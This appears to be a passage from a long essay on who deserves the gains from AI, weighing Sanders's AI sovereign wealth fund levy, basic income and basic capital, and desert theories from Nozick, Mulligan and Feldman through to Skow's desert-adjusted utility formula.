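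This leaves a gap in Alperovitz and Daly's argument. They may be right that an AI founder doesn't deserve most of her fortune, but it doesn't follow that the public deserves it. Perhaps nobody does, in which case we need some other principle, such as equality or the greatest total benefit, to decide who gets the money.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument about inheritance avoids the problem because it concerns what the company owes. Suppose each party of hikers at a mountain hut burns the firewood it finds and cuts more before leaving. Hikers who burn the wood without replacing it behave badly, even though the people who cut it are long gone. The next party loses out, but it had not yet done anything to deserve the wood. An AI company could owe something to future generations in the same way.

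Living contributors can deserve a reward in the ordinary sense, so the argument about present-day production fits Sanders's claim better. But that argument covers only a small part of the knowledge behind AI. A defender of the bill who relies on it can't also count the value of older knowledge such as calculus.

### Benefits that nobody asked for

Nozick denied that people owe anything for benefits they didn't request. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines that your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day entertaining everybody with music and stories. He thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, even if you have enjoyed listening from your window. He also thinks nobody may throw books into your house and then demand payment for them. By the same reasoning, AI founders would owe nothing for the knowledge they were born into, because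 they didn't ask for it.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies, unlike the listener at the window, benefit actively: they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. The listener's position would be different if he recorded his neighbours' performances and sold them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think that someone who takes an active part in a cooperative practice can owe it a fair contribution without having agreed to join it.

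This is a good answer to Nozick on the question of duties. But as they note, his argument is about whether other people may use force to collect the payment. The founders may have a duty to give something back even if it would be wrong to force them to. In that case they should make pledges like Anthropic's, but Sanders shouldn't tax them. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that the debt alone would justify the levy. It matters less to most people, who accept taxes on other grounds, such as the need to fund public services.

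### Equal payments for unequal contributions

Equal payments to everyone are a poor way to reward unequal contributions. Under Aristotle's rule of proportion, a historian whose ten books helped train the models should get more than someone who posted a few jokes, and a newborn should get nothing.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can measure each person's contribution to the present stock of knowledge, so the best practical way to pay the contributors is to make sure everybody benefits. This is reasonable when we know nothing about the individuals. If ten people each own an unknown part of a sum of money, and nobody can find out more, equal shares are a sensible compromise.

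But we do know something about many of them, such as that the historian has contributed and the baby hasn't. We could use that knowledge to pay identifiable authors separately and divide the rest equally. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest that children could benefit through investment in the future of the knowledge system, which bases the case for including them on what they may do rather than what they have done. The two researchers accept that people may disagree about whether the shares should be equal.

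They also suggest that humanity may own natural resources in common. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the uncultivated earth was everybody's property, so landowners owed a payment to everyone else. If that is right, babies and fishermen have a claim on AI companies for the minerals they use. But that claim would come from ownership, and its size would depend on the value of the minerals rather than on the companies' share prices.

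### A dividend for Americans only

Sanders argues that AI must benefit humanity because humanity built it, yet the bill would benefit only people in the United States, who make up about 4 per cent of the world's population. If the $350 billion were split equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $43. The mismatch is worst for people to whom his argument seems to apply most clearly, such as Indian programmers who answered questions on public forums and Congolese miners.

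A defender could say that Americans contributed more than their share, because their taxes funded much of the early research and because much of the training data is in English. That might justify paying Americans more, but it can't justify paying a Canadian novelist nothing.

The US Congress can't run a worldwide welfare system. Other countries can tax their own AI companies, but most don't have any large ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's own policy paper focuses mostly on the United States but stresses that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Congress could send part of the dividend abroad. The main obstacle is probably that voters wouldn't support it, but contributors abroad don't deserve less because they can't vote in American elections.

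### Oil in Alaska and Norway

Sanders's office cites Alaska and Norway as precedents. Alaska owns the oil under its state lands, leases the land to companies and takes a royalty on what they pump. Its constitution sends at least a quarter of the royalties to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has over $89 billion, according to a summary of Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Norway's government owns the petroleum under its seabed, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* compares the proposed AI fund to Norway's oil-funded one.

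These funds don't depend on any claim about desert. No Alaskan made the oil, and a child in Anchorage gets the same dividend as a retired driller because Alaska pays its residents as joint owners, whatever they have done. Ownership also determines who gets no share, since nobody thinks Alaska owes Texans one.

Unlike burning oil, using knowledge such as algebra leaves just as much for everybody else. The law also treats old knowledge as free for anyone to use. If AI companies had to pay rent for it, so would every engineer and novelist. Sanders can answer that a company making hundreds of billions of dollars from common knowledge is different from a novelist making a living. That is a sensible reason to tax the company more, but it depends on how much money the company has rather than on its use of common knowledge.

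Payments from a fund like this can vary widely. Alaska paid $3,284 per person in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. If AI companies lost value, families who relied on the dividend would lose income. Sanders's office says the companies will bear the losses and not the government, and the government would lose no money because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

### What equal payments would achieve

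A utilitarian asks whether the payments would do more good than leaving the shares where they are. Leaving aside the effect on investment, they probably would, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93 per cent of shares, as Gardels reports. (The levy would also halve the OpenAI Foundation's percentage stake, which matters more if the Foundation starts giving its money away faster.)

Equal payments are still poorly targeted. Suppose that a quarter of Americans live on $15,000 a year, half on $50,000 and a quarter on $150,000. If welfare rises with the logarithm of income, dividing $350 billion equally among them adds about 9.7 million units of welfare. Giving all of it to the poorest quarter, about $4,100 each, adds about 20.6 million. Giving it to the billion people who live on $1,000 a year adds about 300 million.

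Equal payments have practical advantages, though. They don't shrink when someone earns more, so they don't discourage people from taking a job. Officials don't have to decide who qualifies, and a programme that pays every voter is hard to abolish.

The fund would also act as a kind of insurance. If AI takes over most jobs, shares in AI companies will probably be worth a great deal just when people need the money. That is an argument for Sanders's fund over the one OpenAI describes, which would hold many kinds of company. If AI disappoints, Sanders's fund will pay little, but most people will still have their wages.

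Control of the companies could matter more than the cheques. A utilitarian who fears an AI catastrophe may welcome public directors who can put safety ahead of profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that giving the government board seats would create perverse incentives and slow innovation. A state that depends on AI profits may also be reluctant to regulate the companies or break up a monopoly. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that the companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own weak profits. Sanders's bill addresses part of this worry by forbidding the use of the fund to rescue failing firms.

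R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* points out that Sanders also wants to ban data centres until Congress passes new safety laws. He could coherently hold that safety is worth more than growth, but then he can't also expect $7 trillion, because investors value AI companies on the assumption that they will build many data centres.

### Whether investors would expect another levy

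As with profits, the levy can't undo what the companies have already built, but it may deter future investors. It is also less of a one-time tax than Sanders suggests. After the first payment, a company would have to give the fund a free share for every new share it issued, including shares it gave to employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of which the fund already owns, wants to raise $10 billion for a project worth $15 billion. New investors will pay only what their shares are worth, so they break even. The fund ends up $7.5 billion better off and the old private owners $2.5 billion worse off, although the project creates $5 billion of value. Those owners gain only from projects worth more than twice what they cost. The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, because the fund would then share the cost, but many young AI companies have no profits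 to reinvest.

Start-ups would know about the levy from the beginning. The investor who backed ten companies and needed $200 million from the one that succeeded would need her stake to be worth $400 million before the levy. A company with AI sales of $190 million would have a strong reason to stop growing.

The fear of another levy could do even more damage. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year and think there is a one in ten chance each year of losing half their shares, they will invest only in companies they expect to grow by almost 16 per cent in a year without a levy. If the chance is one in fifty, about 11 per cent is enough. The damage depends on whether the government can persuade investors that it won't impose another levy, and it will be tempted to do so after raising $7 trillion without a visible disaster.

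The economic historian Barry Eichengreen, in *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1990), found that most attempts at large one-time taxes on wealth failed because long political debates gave owners time to move their money or organise against the tax. The main success was in Japan after the Second World War, under military occupation. Sanders's levy could face the same problem, since it would take effect 90 days after becoming law, following months of argument in Congress. The bill includes rules to stop companies from escaping by moving abroad, but they can't stop investors from putting new money into something else.

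A small, expected tax avoids the fear of sudden loss. Under Altman's tax of 2.5 per cent a year, an investor who wants a 10 per cent annual return needs the company to grow in value by about 12.8 per cent a year. The tax would still discourage some projects, and the fund would take decades to reach the size that Sanders wants at once. Alaska's oil companies are better placed than AI investors would be under either plan, because they know the royalty before they decide whether to drill.

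## Income for people whose work is no longer needed

A public dividend of $1,000 a year would be a useful addition to a wage, but nobody could live on it, and many people will have no wage if machines come to do most of the work. Several proposals would give everyone enough to live on, but they raise a hard question for anyone who thinks income should follow contribution.

### Cash, services or capital

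Universal basic income would give people cash, and universal basic capital would give them assets to live on, such as shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Universal basic services would cover all basic needs for free, including food, housing, education and health care.

Trammell and Ho compared these proposals in June 2026, along with sovereign wealth funds like the one Sanders wants, and found that they differ mainly in how much control over capital they give citizens. Under a basic income, citizens' only control is their vote for the government that taxes the owners. A state with a wealth fund can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. With basic capital, citizens can vote the shares themselves. As an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a switch that turns off a piece of valuable equipment, so that people could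 stop the machines much as strikers stop work.

Control over the source of income matters if governments might stop supporting people whose labour is worth little. Suppose that a basic income pays $20,000 a year but has a 5 per cent chance of abolition each year, while basic capital pays $15,000 a year with a 1 per cent chance. These chances are invented, but with them a person would receive on average about $370,000 from the basic income over 50 years and $590,000 from the basic capital. Trammell and Ho think that fearing a loss of government support may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already pay large sums to elderly and disabled people whose labour few employers want.

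People could also use their cash to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead of cash. Many people might save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and the state may be able to manage large holdings more cheaply than individuals can.

### Where the money would come from

In a hypothetical economy of three people with a total income of 100, one worker earns 40, another earns 20, and the owner of the machines gets 40. After automation, the workers earn 4 and 2, and the owner gets 94.

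If the government takes half of all wages to fund a basic income, it raises 3 and can pay each person 1. Taking half of the owner's income instead raises 47, enough to pay each person almost 16. The government could also divide the machines equally, which would give each person about 31 from capital and bring their total incomes to about 35, 33 and 31.

Growiec and colleagues reached a similar result in September 2026 with a more general model. Once AI can do every essential task, they argue, the only effective policies target the ownership of physical capital, such as chips and robots, or the income from it. These include basic capital, which spreads the ownership, and a basic income funded by capital taxes, which spreads the proceeds. This slightly overstates their case, since their own results show that taxes on land, energy and consumption would also reduce income inequality, though less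 reliably. A tax on AI software could help for a while, but it would raise less revenue as hardware became the scarce resource.

A basic income also has to grow with the economy. If it starts at 20 per cent of average income and stays fixed while average income grows by 10 per cent a year, it will be worth only 3 per cent of average income after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for slow increases. Basic capital grows by itself, but they think the government would have to stop people from selling their holdings to keep ownership from becoming concentrated again.

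The model makes few assumptions about people's preferences or how markets work, and the three economists take no position on how much inequality is acceptable.

### Pay by contribution when machines do the work

In the three-person economy, paying people by their present contribution leaves the workers with 6 per cent of the total. If the economy has also grown tenfold, that share is worth as much as their old wages, so they needn't be poor. But the first worker, who used to earn as much as the owner, now earns less than a twentieth as much, although he may be working just as hard.

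Hurka's formula, which multiplies contribution by effort, does little to justify an income for people whose work is no longer needed. A translator who spends a month on a novel that software can translate in a minute contributes almost nothing, so multiplying her contribution by her effort still gives a very small number.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that labour has also been a way of distributing income, and calls it a mistake to equate human worth with market demand for labour. A desert theorist can agree that the translator's low pay does not reflect her worth as a person. But if he thinks she deserves income only for what she contributes, he must still conclude that she deserves very little income.

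Bruenig (2013), in *Leftist desert theory*, objects that desert by contribution would seem to leave unemployed, elderly and disabled people with little or no claim to anything. Most defenders of desert add another principle, such as need, to cover these people. After full automation, that added principle would have to cover almost everyone.

### From automation to basic income

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, sets out a popular argument for basic income as follows:

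1. Automation will make most human work superfluous.
2. Society should support the superfluous workers.
3. So some of the gains from automation should fund a universal basic income.

Nieswandt rejects the first step. In her example, a factory has 100 workers who make 2,000 pairs of shoes a day, and the owner can buy robots that double each worker's output. He could buy 50 robots and dismiss half the workers, or buy 100, keep everyone and make 4,000 pairs. If he can sell the extra shoes at the same price, he earns twice as much by keeping everyone. So competition leads to more shoes, rather than more leisure or mass unemployment. She credits unions and legislation, rather than machines, with having shortened the working day.

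Nieswandt's example depends on the robots needing workers to finish the shoes. If robots can do everything, the owner has no reason to keep any workers, however many shoes he can sell. In 2020 Nieswandt cited a consensus among researchers that AI would remain limited to narrow, repetitive tasks, but later systems have gone beyond such tasks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that unemployment depends on how quickly new tasks for people replace the old ones. If no new tasks appear, unemployment can approach half the workforce. If enough do, it settles at between 10 and 20 per cent after a larger spike.

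Nieswandt's second criticism holds even if she is wrong about jobs. She says that the argument, despite looking radical, accepts that the owners of the robots are entitled to all the income the robots generate. Everyone else receives support because they can't work, as people on welfare do now. She points out that shareholders and welfare recipients both live off other people's work, yet the public tends to see shareholders' income as merited and welfare as charity. She adds that when a robot doubles its users' output, it isn't obvious that only its buyer deserves the increase.

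She doesn't argue that the owners' claim is false, only that supporters of the argument have taken it for granted. They could reply that people should not go hungry whether or not the owners deserve their profits. But an argument from need justifies giving people only what they need. If each worker in the three-person economy needs 15, the owner must hand over 24 and can keep 70. People who want the workers to share fully in the gains need to show that the workers have a claim to more than support.

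### Other things people might deserve payment for

A desert theorist can try to base such a claim on facts other than present contribution. Suppose a government has $120,000 a year to divide among four people. Rosa trained for two years, worked for 30 and has lost a job that paid $40,000. Tom trained for six years, worked for six and has lost a job that paid $80,000. Mei has never had a paid job and looks after her disabled son. Leo has just left school.

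| Desert base | Rosa | Tom | Mei | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past work (years in paid jobs) | $100,000 | $20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sacrifice (years of training) | $30,000 | $90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss (lost salary) | $40,000 | $80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposure to AI risk | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Unpaid care | 0 | 0 | $120,000 | 0 |

If the government gave all five equal weight, Rosa would receive $40,000, Tom $44,000, Mei $30,000 and Leo $6,000.

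Paying for past work favours older people with long careers. Rosa's employers have already paid her for those 30 years, so she arguably deserves more only if they paid her too little. In The Inequality Podcast's *Thomas Mulligan Transcript* (2026), Mulligan says that low earners in the United States generally receive less than they deserve and high earners more. If he is right, Rosa may deserve some back pay, but Tom may not. People who grow up after automation will have no past work to reward, so they will have no claim of this kind to an income.

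Sacrifice is a better basis for Tom's claim. He resembles the athlete who gave up a great deal to train for a competition that the organisers then cancelled. But he also gambled that his profession would last, and someone who started the same course once automation was widely expected would have a weaker claim. Compensation for long training would mostly go to graduates, many of whom come from comfortable families.

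Displaced workers can suffer large and lasting losses. Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, cites a study in which 41 per cent of displaced manufacturing workers were still unemployed or had left the labour market three years later. But the people who lose the most from automation often earned the most before it, so full compensation preserves the old inequalities. In the three-person economy, paying the workers exactly the 36 and 18 they lost would restore the old incomes of 40, 20 and 40. If the economy then grew, the owner would keep all the growth.

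It is also unclear why losing a job to a machine should deserve compensation when losing customers to a better baker does not. Nozick's theory requires compensation for people whose rights someone has violated, but an employer who stops buying labour takes nothing that belonged to the worker. Nye argues that even people who find Nozick's principles plausible should help displaced workers. In his version of Singer's pond, Joe refuses to save a drowning child. You are too far away to do it yourself, but you can threaten to ruin the $200 shoes he has left beside you. If that threat is permissible, as it seems to be, then it is sometimes right to force people to prevent great harm when it requires little sacrifice from them. The same reasoning would allow taxes on the rich to help displaced workers.

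Nye's argument is convincing about the child, but it doesn't give displaced workers a special claim. You could threaten Joe's shoes no matter how the child ended up in the pond, and a family that has lost its income to illness is in as much trouble as one that has lost it to AI. Mulligan opposes reparations for slavery for a related reason. He says they would do nothing for a poor white child in Appalachia and would pay some black children who are already well off, and he would rather give every child an equal start. By the same reasoning, payments for displacement would help Tom but not Leo. Leo may have lost a career too, but nobody can say what it would have been, which is a reason to pay everyone his age the same amount.

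Of the five, only exposure to risk supports something close to equal shares. If developers build systems that could cause a catastrophe, they endanger nearly everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry, and most people never agreed to the risk. Dangerous jobs often pay extra. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a person who faced an extra one in 10,000 chance of dying each year could ask for about $1,300 a year. Paying that to eight billion people would cost a little over $10 trillion a year, or about a tenth of what the world produces.

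Nobody knows the true risk, and the claim to compensation would shrink as the risk did. The shares are also equal only if we value every life equally, whereas compensation based on what people would accept for taking a risk would pay the rich more.

People who do unpaid care can claim an income based on their contribution, and automation may not remove that claim. In *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns define work as activity that meets other people's needs, paid or unpaid. They expect robots to take over most of the physical side of care, such as cooking and cleaning. But raising a child or keeping an old man company also takes attention and empathy, which they think machines can't supply because machines lack the necessary feelings. Some lonely people might be content with a good imitation, so Althorpe and Finneron-Burns may overestimate how much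 of this work will remain.

Paying carers would mainly benefit women, who do most of this work. Payments would be equal only if everyone did the same amount of care. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns argue that justice requires people to share the burdens of care equally once it is the main work left.

### Inherited machines

In Mulligan's example of a community garden, Anne and Beth deserve shares of the harvest in proportion to what they contribute. Suppose that a machine Beth inherited from her father now grows nearly everything. In the interview, Mulligan discusses an heir who invests $10 million and receives $500,000 a year. He says the money contributes to the economy, but "it's not his contribution". He also says in 3:16 AM's *Meritocracy Rules* that interest on an inheritance reflects the merits of one's ancestors. By his standard, Beth doesn't deserve what the machine produces.

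Mulligan thinks people can deserve some income from capital, such as the interest a surgeon earns by saving part of a salary she deserves. But on his view, most of the income in the three-person economy is still undeserved. Suppose the owner inherited three quarters of his machines, and a third of the income from the rest is economic rent. He then deserves about 16 of his 94. Together with the workers' 6, about 22 of the total 100 is deserved.

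The undeserved part would grow in the next generation, because few people could save a fortune from wages that made up only 6 per cent of income. Nearly everyone who owned machines would have inherited them or bought them with inherited money, so Mulligan's proposal to tax away most inheritance would matter more after automation than it does now.

His view doesn't settle who should get the other 78. If we divided it in proportion to what people deserve, the owner would end up with about 72 of the 100 and the workers with about 18 and 9, while someone who couldn't work would get nothing. Even if nobody deserves a larger share than anyone else, that wouldn't justify equal shares. If ten people find a wallet and none of them deserves the money, it doesn't follow that each deserves a tenth.

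The economist Herbert Simon saw no moral basis for an inalienable right to inherit resources or to keep everything one acquires. Like Alperovitz and Daly's argument, this leaves open who should get those resources instead.

Mulligan's principle of equal opportunity may fill the gap. Today an equal start mostly means good schools and no large inheritances. Schooling won't do much to equalise people's prospects when wages are 6 per cent of income, so an equal start would probably have to include equal capital. This would be something like universal basic capital, but given only at the start of adult life. A meritocrat would presumably let Anne invest well and buy Beth's shares, whereas Growiec and colleagues would forbid the sale to keep ownership from concentrating again.

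### People who could contribute and don't

Many people object to basic income because it would support those who could contribute but choose not to. They see society as a cooperative arrangement in which people who accept the benefits should do their part. Rawls said that people who surf all day off Malibu must support themselves and are not entitled to public funds. A 2022 essay in the socialist journal Catalyst takes a similar view from further left, contrasting an older socialism, in which everyone shares the necessary work, with the newer hope that a basic income will free people from work altogether.

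The reciprocity objection is less harsh than the principle of desert by contribution, because it applies only to people who could do something useful and refuse. Someone too ill to work contributes nothing and so deserves nothing under the contribution principle, but they aren't taking advantage of anyone.

It is hard, however, to tell people who can't work from people who could. *Atlas Nods* (Fleischer and Hemel 2017) gives this as a reason why even libertarians might support unconditional payments. If 1,000 people ask for support, 50 of them could work, and officials misjudge one person in ten, the officials will catch 45 of the 50 but also turn away 95 people who can't work. Someone who thinks it is worse to turn away people who can't work than to pay people who could will prefer to pay everybody.

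The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued, against Rawls, that people who surf instead of working should receive an income because good jobs are scarce resources. When there are fewer jobs than people who want them, those who have one enjoy an advantage that others would pay for. Taxing that advantage and sharing the proceeds compensates the surfer for leaving a job to someone else. The argument works well while some good jobs remain, but if wages nearly vanish, there will be little of that advantage to tax.

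By then the objection may be much weaker. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns think it makes sense to value contributing while society depends on everyone doing their part, but less sense once machines do most of the work. If both workers in the three-person economy went surfing, the total would fall only from 100 to 94. Power (2018) likewise argues in *Idle, Able-Bodied and Undeserving* that the case for making a good life depend on work weakens when goods are plentiful and jobs are scarce.

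Care is an important exception. If old people still need human company, a surfer who never visits anyone leaves more of the visiting to Mei. One answer is the economist Anthony Atkinson's "participation income", which would go to everyone who does something useful, including unpaid care. That would meet the objection, but officials would again have to judge who qualified, and it would be awkward to check whether someone had really kept her father company.

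Anyone who raises the objection should also apply it to the rich. The heir in Mulligan's example lives on other people's work as much as the surfer does, and far more comfortably. A society that made the surfer work for his $15,000 but let the heir collect $500,000 for doing nothing would be enforcing reciprocity only on people without capital.

### Paying by need and effect

If Rosa, Tom, Mei and Leo have nothing else to live on and get the same welfare from the same income, a utilitarian gives each of them $30,000, whatever they did in the past. She would pay the same to four strangers who had never worked. A person's past matters to her only if it helps her predict what the money would do. For example, Rosa may have a mortgage that she took out when she had a salary, and suddenly losing that salary may hurt her more than never having had it.

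As with Sanders's dividend, a utilitarian would not pay the rich as much as the poor. Suppose the government takes 47 from the owner in the three-person economy and measures welfare by the logarithm of income. Sharing the money equally among all three gives total welfare of 9.99, while giving it all to the workers, so that each ends up with 26.5, gives 10.40. Paying the owner a basic income too makes sense only if it is cheaper or more popular than leaving him out.

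The utilitarian would not worry much about workers quitting either. If the payments led both of them to quit, each would have 23.5 and the total would be 10.16, which is still better than equal payments with everybody working. According to Growiec and colleagues, trials of basic income generally find only limited reductions in work. Nieswandt warns that a permanent scheme might reduce work more, because people who know a trial will end have a good reason to keep their jobs. After full automation, even a larger reduction would do very little harm.

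The effect on investors matters more. If taking half of the owner's income lets the economy grow by 8 per cent a year, and taking 30 per cent lets it grow by 10 per cent, workers are better off with the higher tax at first but with the lower one after about 24 years. These growth rates are guesses. Owners could also move their machines abroad, so Growiec and colleagues think capital taxes may require international cooperation.

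Utilitarians may also have reason to compensate displaced workers in particular. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate too much because each ignores most of the spending lost when it dismisses workers. Suppose there are ten equal firms, and replacing a group of workers saves one firm 30 in wages but costs the ten firms 50 in lost sales. The firm that automates bears only 5 of that loss, so it goes ahead, although the firms together are 20 worse off. A basic income protects the workers' living standards but changes neither the wage saving nor the lost sales. Severance pay or wage insurance that replaced half of the lost spending would cut the loss to 25, and automating would then leave the firms 5 better off. This reason for paying displaced workers holds only as long as the payments have that effect on firms and spending.

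A person can also need more income but benefit less from it. If Mei's son must spend $10,000 a year on equipment before he can live as well as other people, a utilitarian gives him $10,000 more than everyone else. But if his disability instead halves the welfare he gets from any income, the greatest total on the logarithmic measure requires giving him half as much as everyone else. Amartya Sen used a case like this in *On Economic Inequality* (1973) to criticise utilitarianism for giving less to a person who is already worse off.

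## A total that gives deserved benefits more weight

In Sen's case, maximizing total welfare leaves a disabled person with less money because he gets less welfare from each pound. By the same reasoning, a thief should keep the goods if he would enjoy them more than their owner would. Some philosophers want to avoid results like these while still maximizing a total, so they give a benefit more weight in the total when the recipient deserves it.

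### The Haves and the Have Nots

Feldman (1997), in *Adjusting utility for justice*, imagines a world with two groups of people. The Haves have always enjoyed a great deal of pleasure from goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots rightfully own those goods but have struggled all their lives without any pleasure, and they are decent to everyone, including the Haves. You have some extra goods and must give all of them to one group.

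Feldman stipulates that the new goods will produce the same amount of pleasure whichever group gets them, so a utilitarian who adds up the pleasure has no reason to favor the Have Nots. She could point to their disappointment at losing out again, but not if they had stopped hoping for anything.

The result gets worse if the example changes slightly, so that the goods would bring the Haves 110 units of pleasure and the Have Nots only 100. The plain total then favours the Haves. Diminishing marginal utility usually means that goods bring more pleasure to people who have less, but some goods are worth more to people who already own a lot. A free AI tutor, for example, is more useful to a family with fast internet and a quiet room than to a family without electricity.

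A utilitarian can answer that, in real life, rewarding thieves encourages theft and angers their victims. But as Vallentyne (1995) points out in *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, this makes her sensitive only to people's beliefs about justice, which may lead them to riot, and not to justice itself. If nobody knew about the thefts, she would have no objection to rewarding the thieves.

### Gains and losses in different lives

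Rawls thought that utilitarians go wrong here because they treat a whole society like one person. It makes sense for a woman to have a painful operation if it brings her years of good health. She loses 10 units of welfare now, gains 11 later and is better off by 1. If Ana loses 10 and Ben gains 11, the total also rises by 1, but nobody is better off by 1, and Ben's gain does not compensate Ana for her loss. Utilitarianism, Rawls concluded in *A Theory of Justice*, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this problem the separateness of persons.

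Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, defended the utilitarians by questioning how separate people are. He argued that a chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects you to yourself in forty years, and that the connection weakens with time. If you are only loosely connected to your future self, asking you to give something up for her is a little like asking you to give it up for a stranger. The line between lives then matters less than Rawls supposed. But the argument could also make us more worried about sacrifices within a single life, instead of less worried about sacrifices between people.

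In *The Right, the Good and the Problem of Distinct Identities*, Wigley describes the usual choice for utilitarians as one between playing down how much it matters that people are separate, as Parfit does, and accepting Rawls's view that justice is an external limit on pursuing the good. Feldman tries to avoid both by counting justice as part of the total.

### Feldman's weights

Feldman's solution, first published in 1995, still adds up pleasures and pains but adjusts the value of each according to what the person deserves. A pleasure counts for more if the person deserves it and for less if she doesn't. A pain is worse if the person deserves pleasure and less bad if she deserves pain.

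Suppose each unit of pleasure counts for half if it goes to a Have and for one and a half if it goes to a Have Not. The Haves' 110 units are then worth 55, and the Have Nots' 100 units are worth 150.

According to Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, Feldman thinks what a person deserves depends on several things, including how much pleasure she has already had, how morally worthy she is, what rights and legitimate claims she has, and how conscientiously she has tried. These all favour the Have Nots, but in other cases they can conflict. An heir who never stole anything has still had a lot of pleasure, so on that ground his next unit counts for less than a poor man's, even if the two are equally kind and hard-working.

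This gives Feldman a reason to help people who have done badly even when they benefit little from the money. Under the plain total, the disabled man got half as much money as everyone else. If his past misfortune makes each unit of his welfare count three times as much as other people's, he gets one and a half times as much as they do.

The weights also make distribution matter, which answers part of Rawls's complaint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith and Jones each deserve 25 units, and a total of this kind can rank giving 25 to each above giving 50 to Smith and none to Jones.

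Weighting benefits by desert doesn't answer the part of the objection about separate lives, because Feldman still lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss. If the new goods would bring the Haves 400 units, those units would count as 200 after weighting, and the thieves would again get the goods. So would any being that benefited far more from resources than people do.

The same problem arises in a case often used against utilitarians, in which a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and save five others with his organs. Feldman thinks his theory can handle it, presumably because the healthy patient deserves to keps his life. But the other five don't deserve to die either. If all six would lose the same number of good years by dying, then on his theory the surgeon should hold back only if the healthy patient's years count more than five times as much as theirs. If his organs could save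 ten people, his years would have to count more than ten times as much. It is hard to believe that what he deserves depends on how many people his organs could save.

### How much the next unit counts

A fixed weight also gives the wrong result when someone already has plenty. Suppose Smith deserves 10 units and has none, while Jones deserves 20 and has 100. We can give 10 more units to one of them. If we multiply each person's welfare by what he deserves, the 10 units add 100 to the total if they go to Smith and 200 if they go to Jones. We would therefore get the larger total by giving them to Jones, who already has five times as much as he deserves.

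Vallentyne distinguishes how much a person deserves overall from how much desert attaches to the next unit of benefit she receives, which could fall as she gets more. If units don't all count equally, we need another way to link the two. He suggests only that, at every level of benefit, the next unit should count for at least as much when it goes to the more deserving person, and that at some level it should count for more.

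A different approach looks at how closely people's welfare fits what they deserve. The Stanford encyclopedia gives a simple formula for what each person adds to the total:

contribution = welfare − the gap between welfare and deserved welfare

At the start, Smith contributes 0 − 10 = −10 and Jones contributes 100 − 80 = 20, for a total of 10. Giving Smith the 10 units raises the total to 30, because his welfare rises to the 10 he deserves and his gap falls to zero. Giving them to Jones leaves the total at 10, because his gap grows as fast as his welfare. In effect, each unit counts double until a person reaches the level he deserves and counts for nothing after that.

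Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, thinks that Feldman's proposal is open to both interpretations. On the "Merit" reading, a benefit's value depends on how much the recipient deserves, as in the multiplication. On the "Fit" reading, it depends on how well her welfare matches what she deserves. A "Fit-Merit" reading combines the two. Persson argues that all three are inadequate, partly because justice involves comparing people, while Feldman calculates each person's contribution to the total separately.

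The simple fit formula doesn't favour equal shares even between two equally deserving people. If each deserves 10 units and there are only 10 to share, most of us would give them 5 each. Each then contributes 5 − 5 = 0, so the total is 0. If one gets everything, he contributes 10 and the other contributes −10, so the total is again 0.

Carlson's *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert* (1997) holds that a good theory must favour equal shares in such cases. Carlson argues that Feldman's theory violates two crucial requirements and that Vallentyne's alternative is similarly flawed, but he thinks Feldman's basic ideas can be developed into something better. His own version contains an adjustable exponent, which Persson tested on a two-person case. With the exponent at 2, giving 10 units to one person and nothing to the other is as good as giving them 3 each, but then giving a single person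 about 9 units has no positive value. With the exponent close to 1, 10 and nothing is roughly as good as 4.5 each, which makes a very unequal division look almost harmless.

Skow (2011), in *How to Adjust Utility for Desert*, explains why it is so easy to go wrong. The basic ideas about desert leave us with "an embarrassment of riches", because a great many formulas fit them. He chooses one and defends it. If w is a person's welfare and d is the welfare she deserves, both of them positive, she contributes

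d × ln[(e/2)(1 + w/d)]

Someone who deserves d and gets exactly that contributes d to the total. If she has w, one more unit adds about d/(d + w), so it always adds something, but less as she gets richer. If two people each deserve 10 and there are 10 units to share, the total is about 14.2 when they split them equally and about 13.1 when one person takes them all.

Skow's formula therefore gives the right result for equal shares without comparing people directly, which partly answers Persson. But suppose one worker is stuck with 5 units, and we can give an equally deserving colleague either 5 or 10. Every sum of this kind is higher if the colleague gets 10. Someone who thinks justice is about comparisons may agree that 10 is better overall and still think it is unfair in some way.

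### Very large populations

Feldman also used desert to answer a problem about population. If only the total matters, a world of ten billion people with 100 units each is worse than a world of two trillion people with one unit each, all with lives barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (1995), Feldman proposes to avoid it with "justicism", a view of value that he traces to the philosopher Franz Brentano.

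Someone who deserves 100 units and gets only one falls 99 short. On the simple fit formula, each such person contributes 1 − 99 = −98, so adding more of them always makes the world worse.

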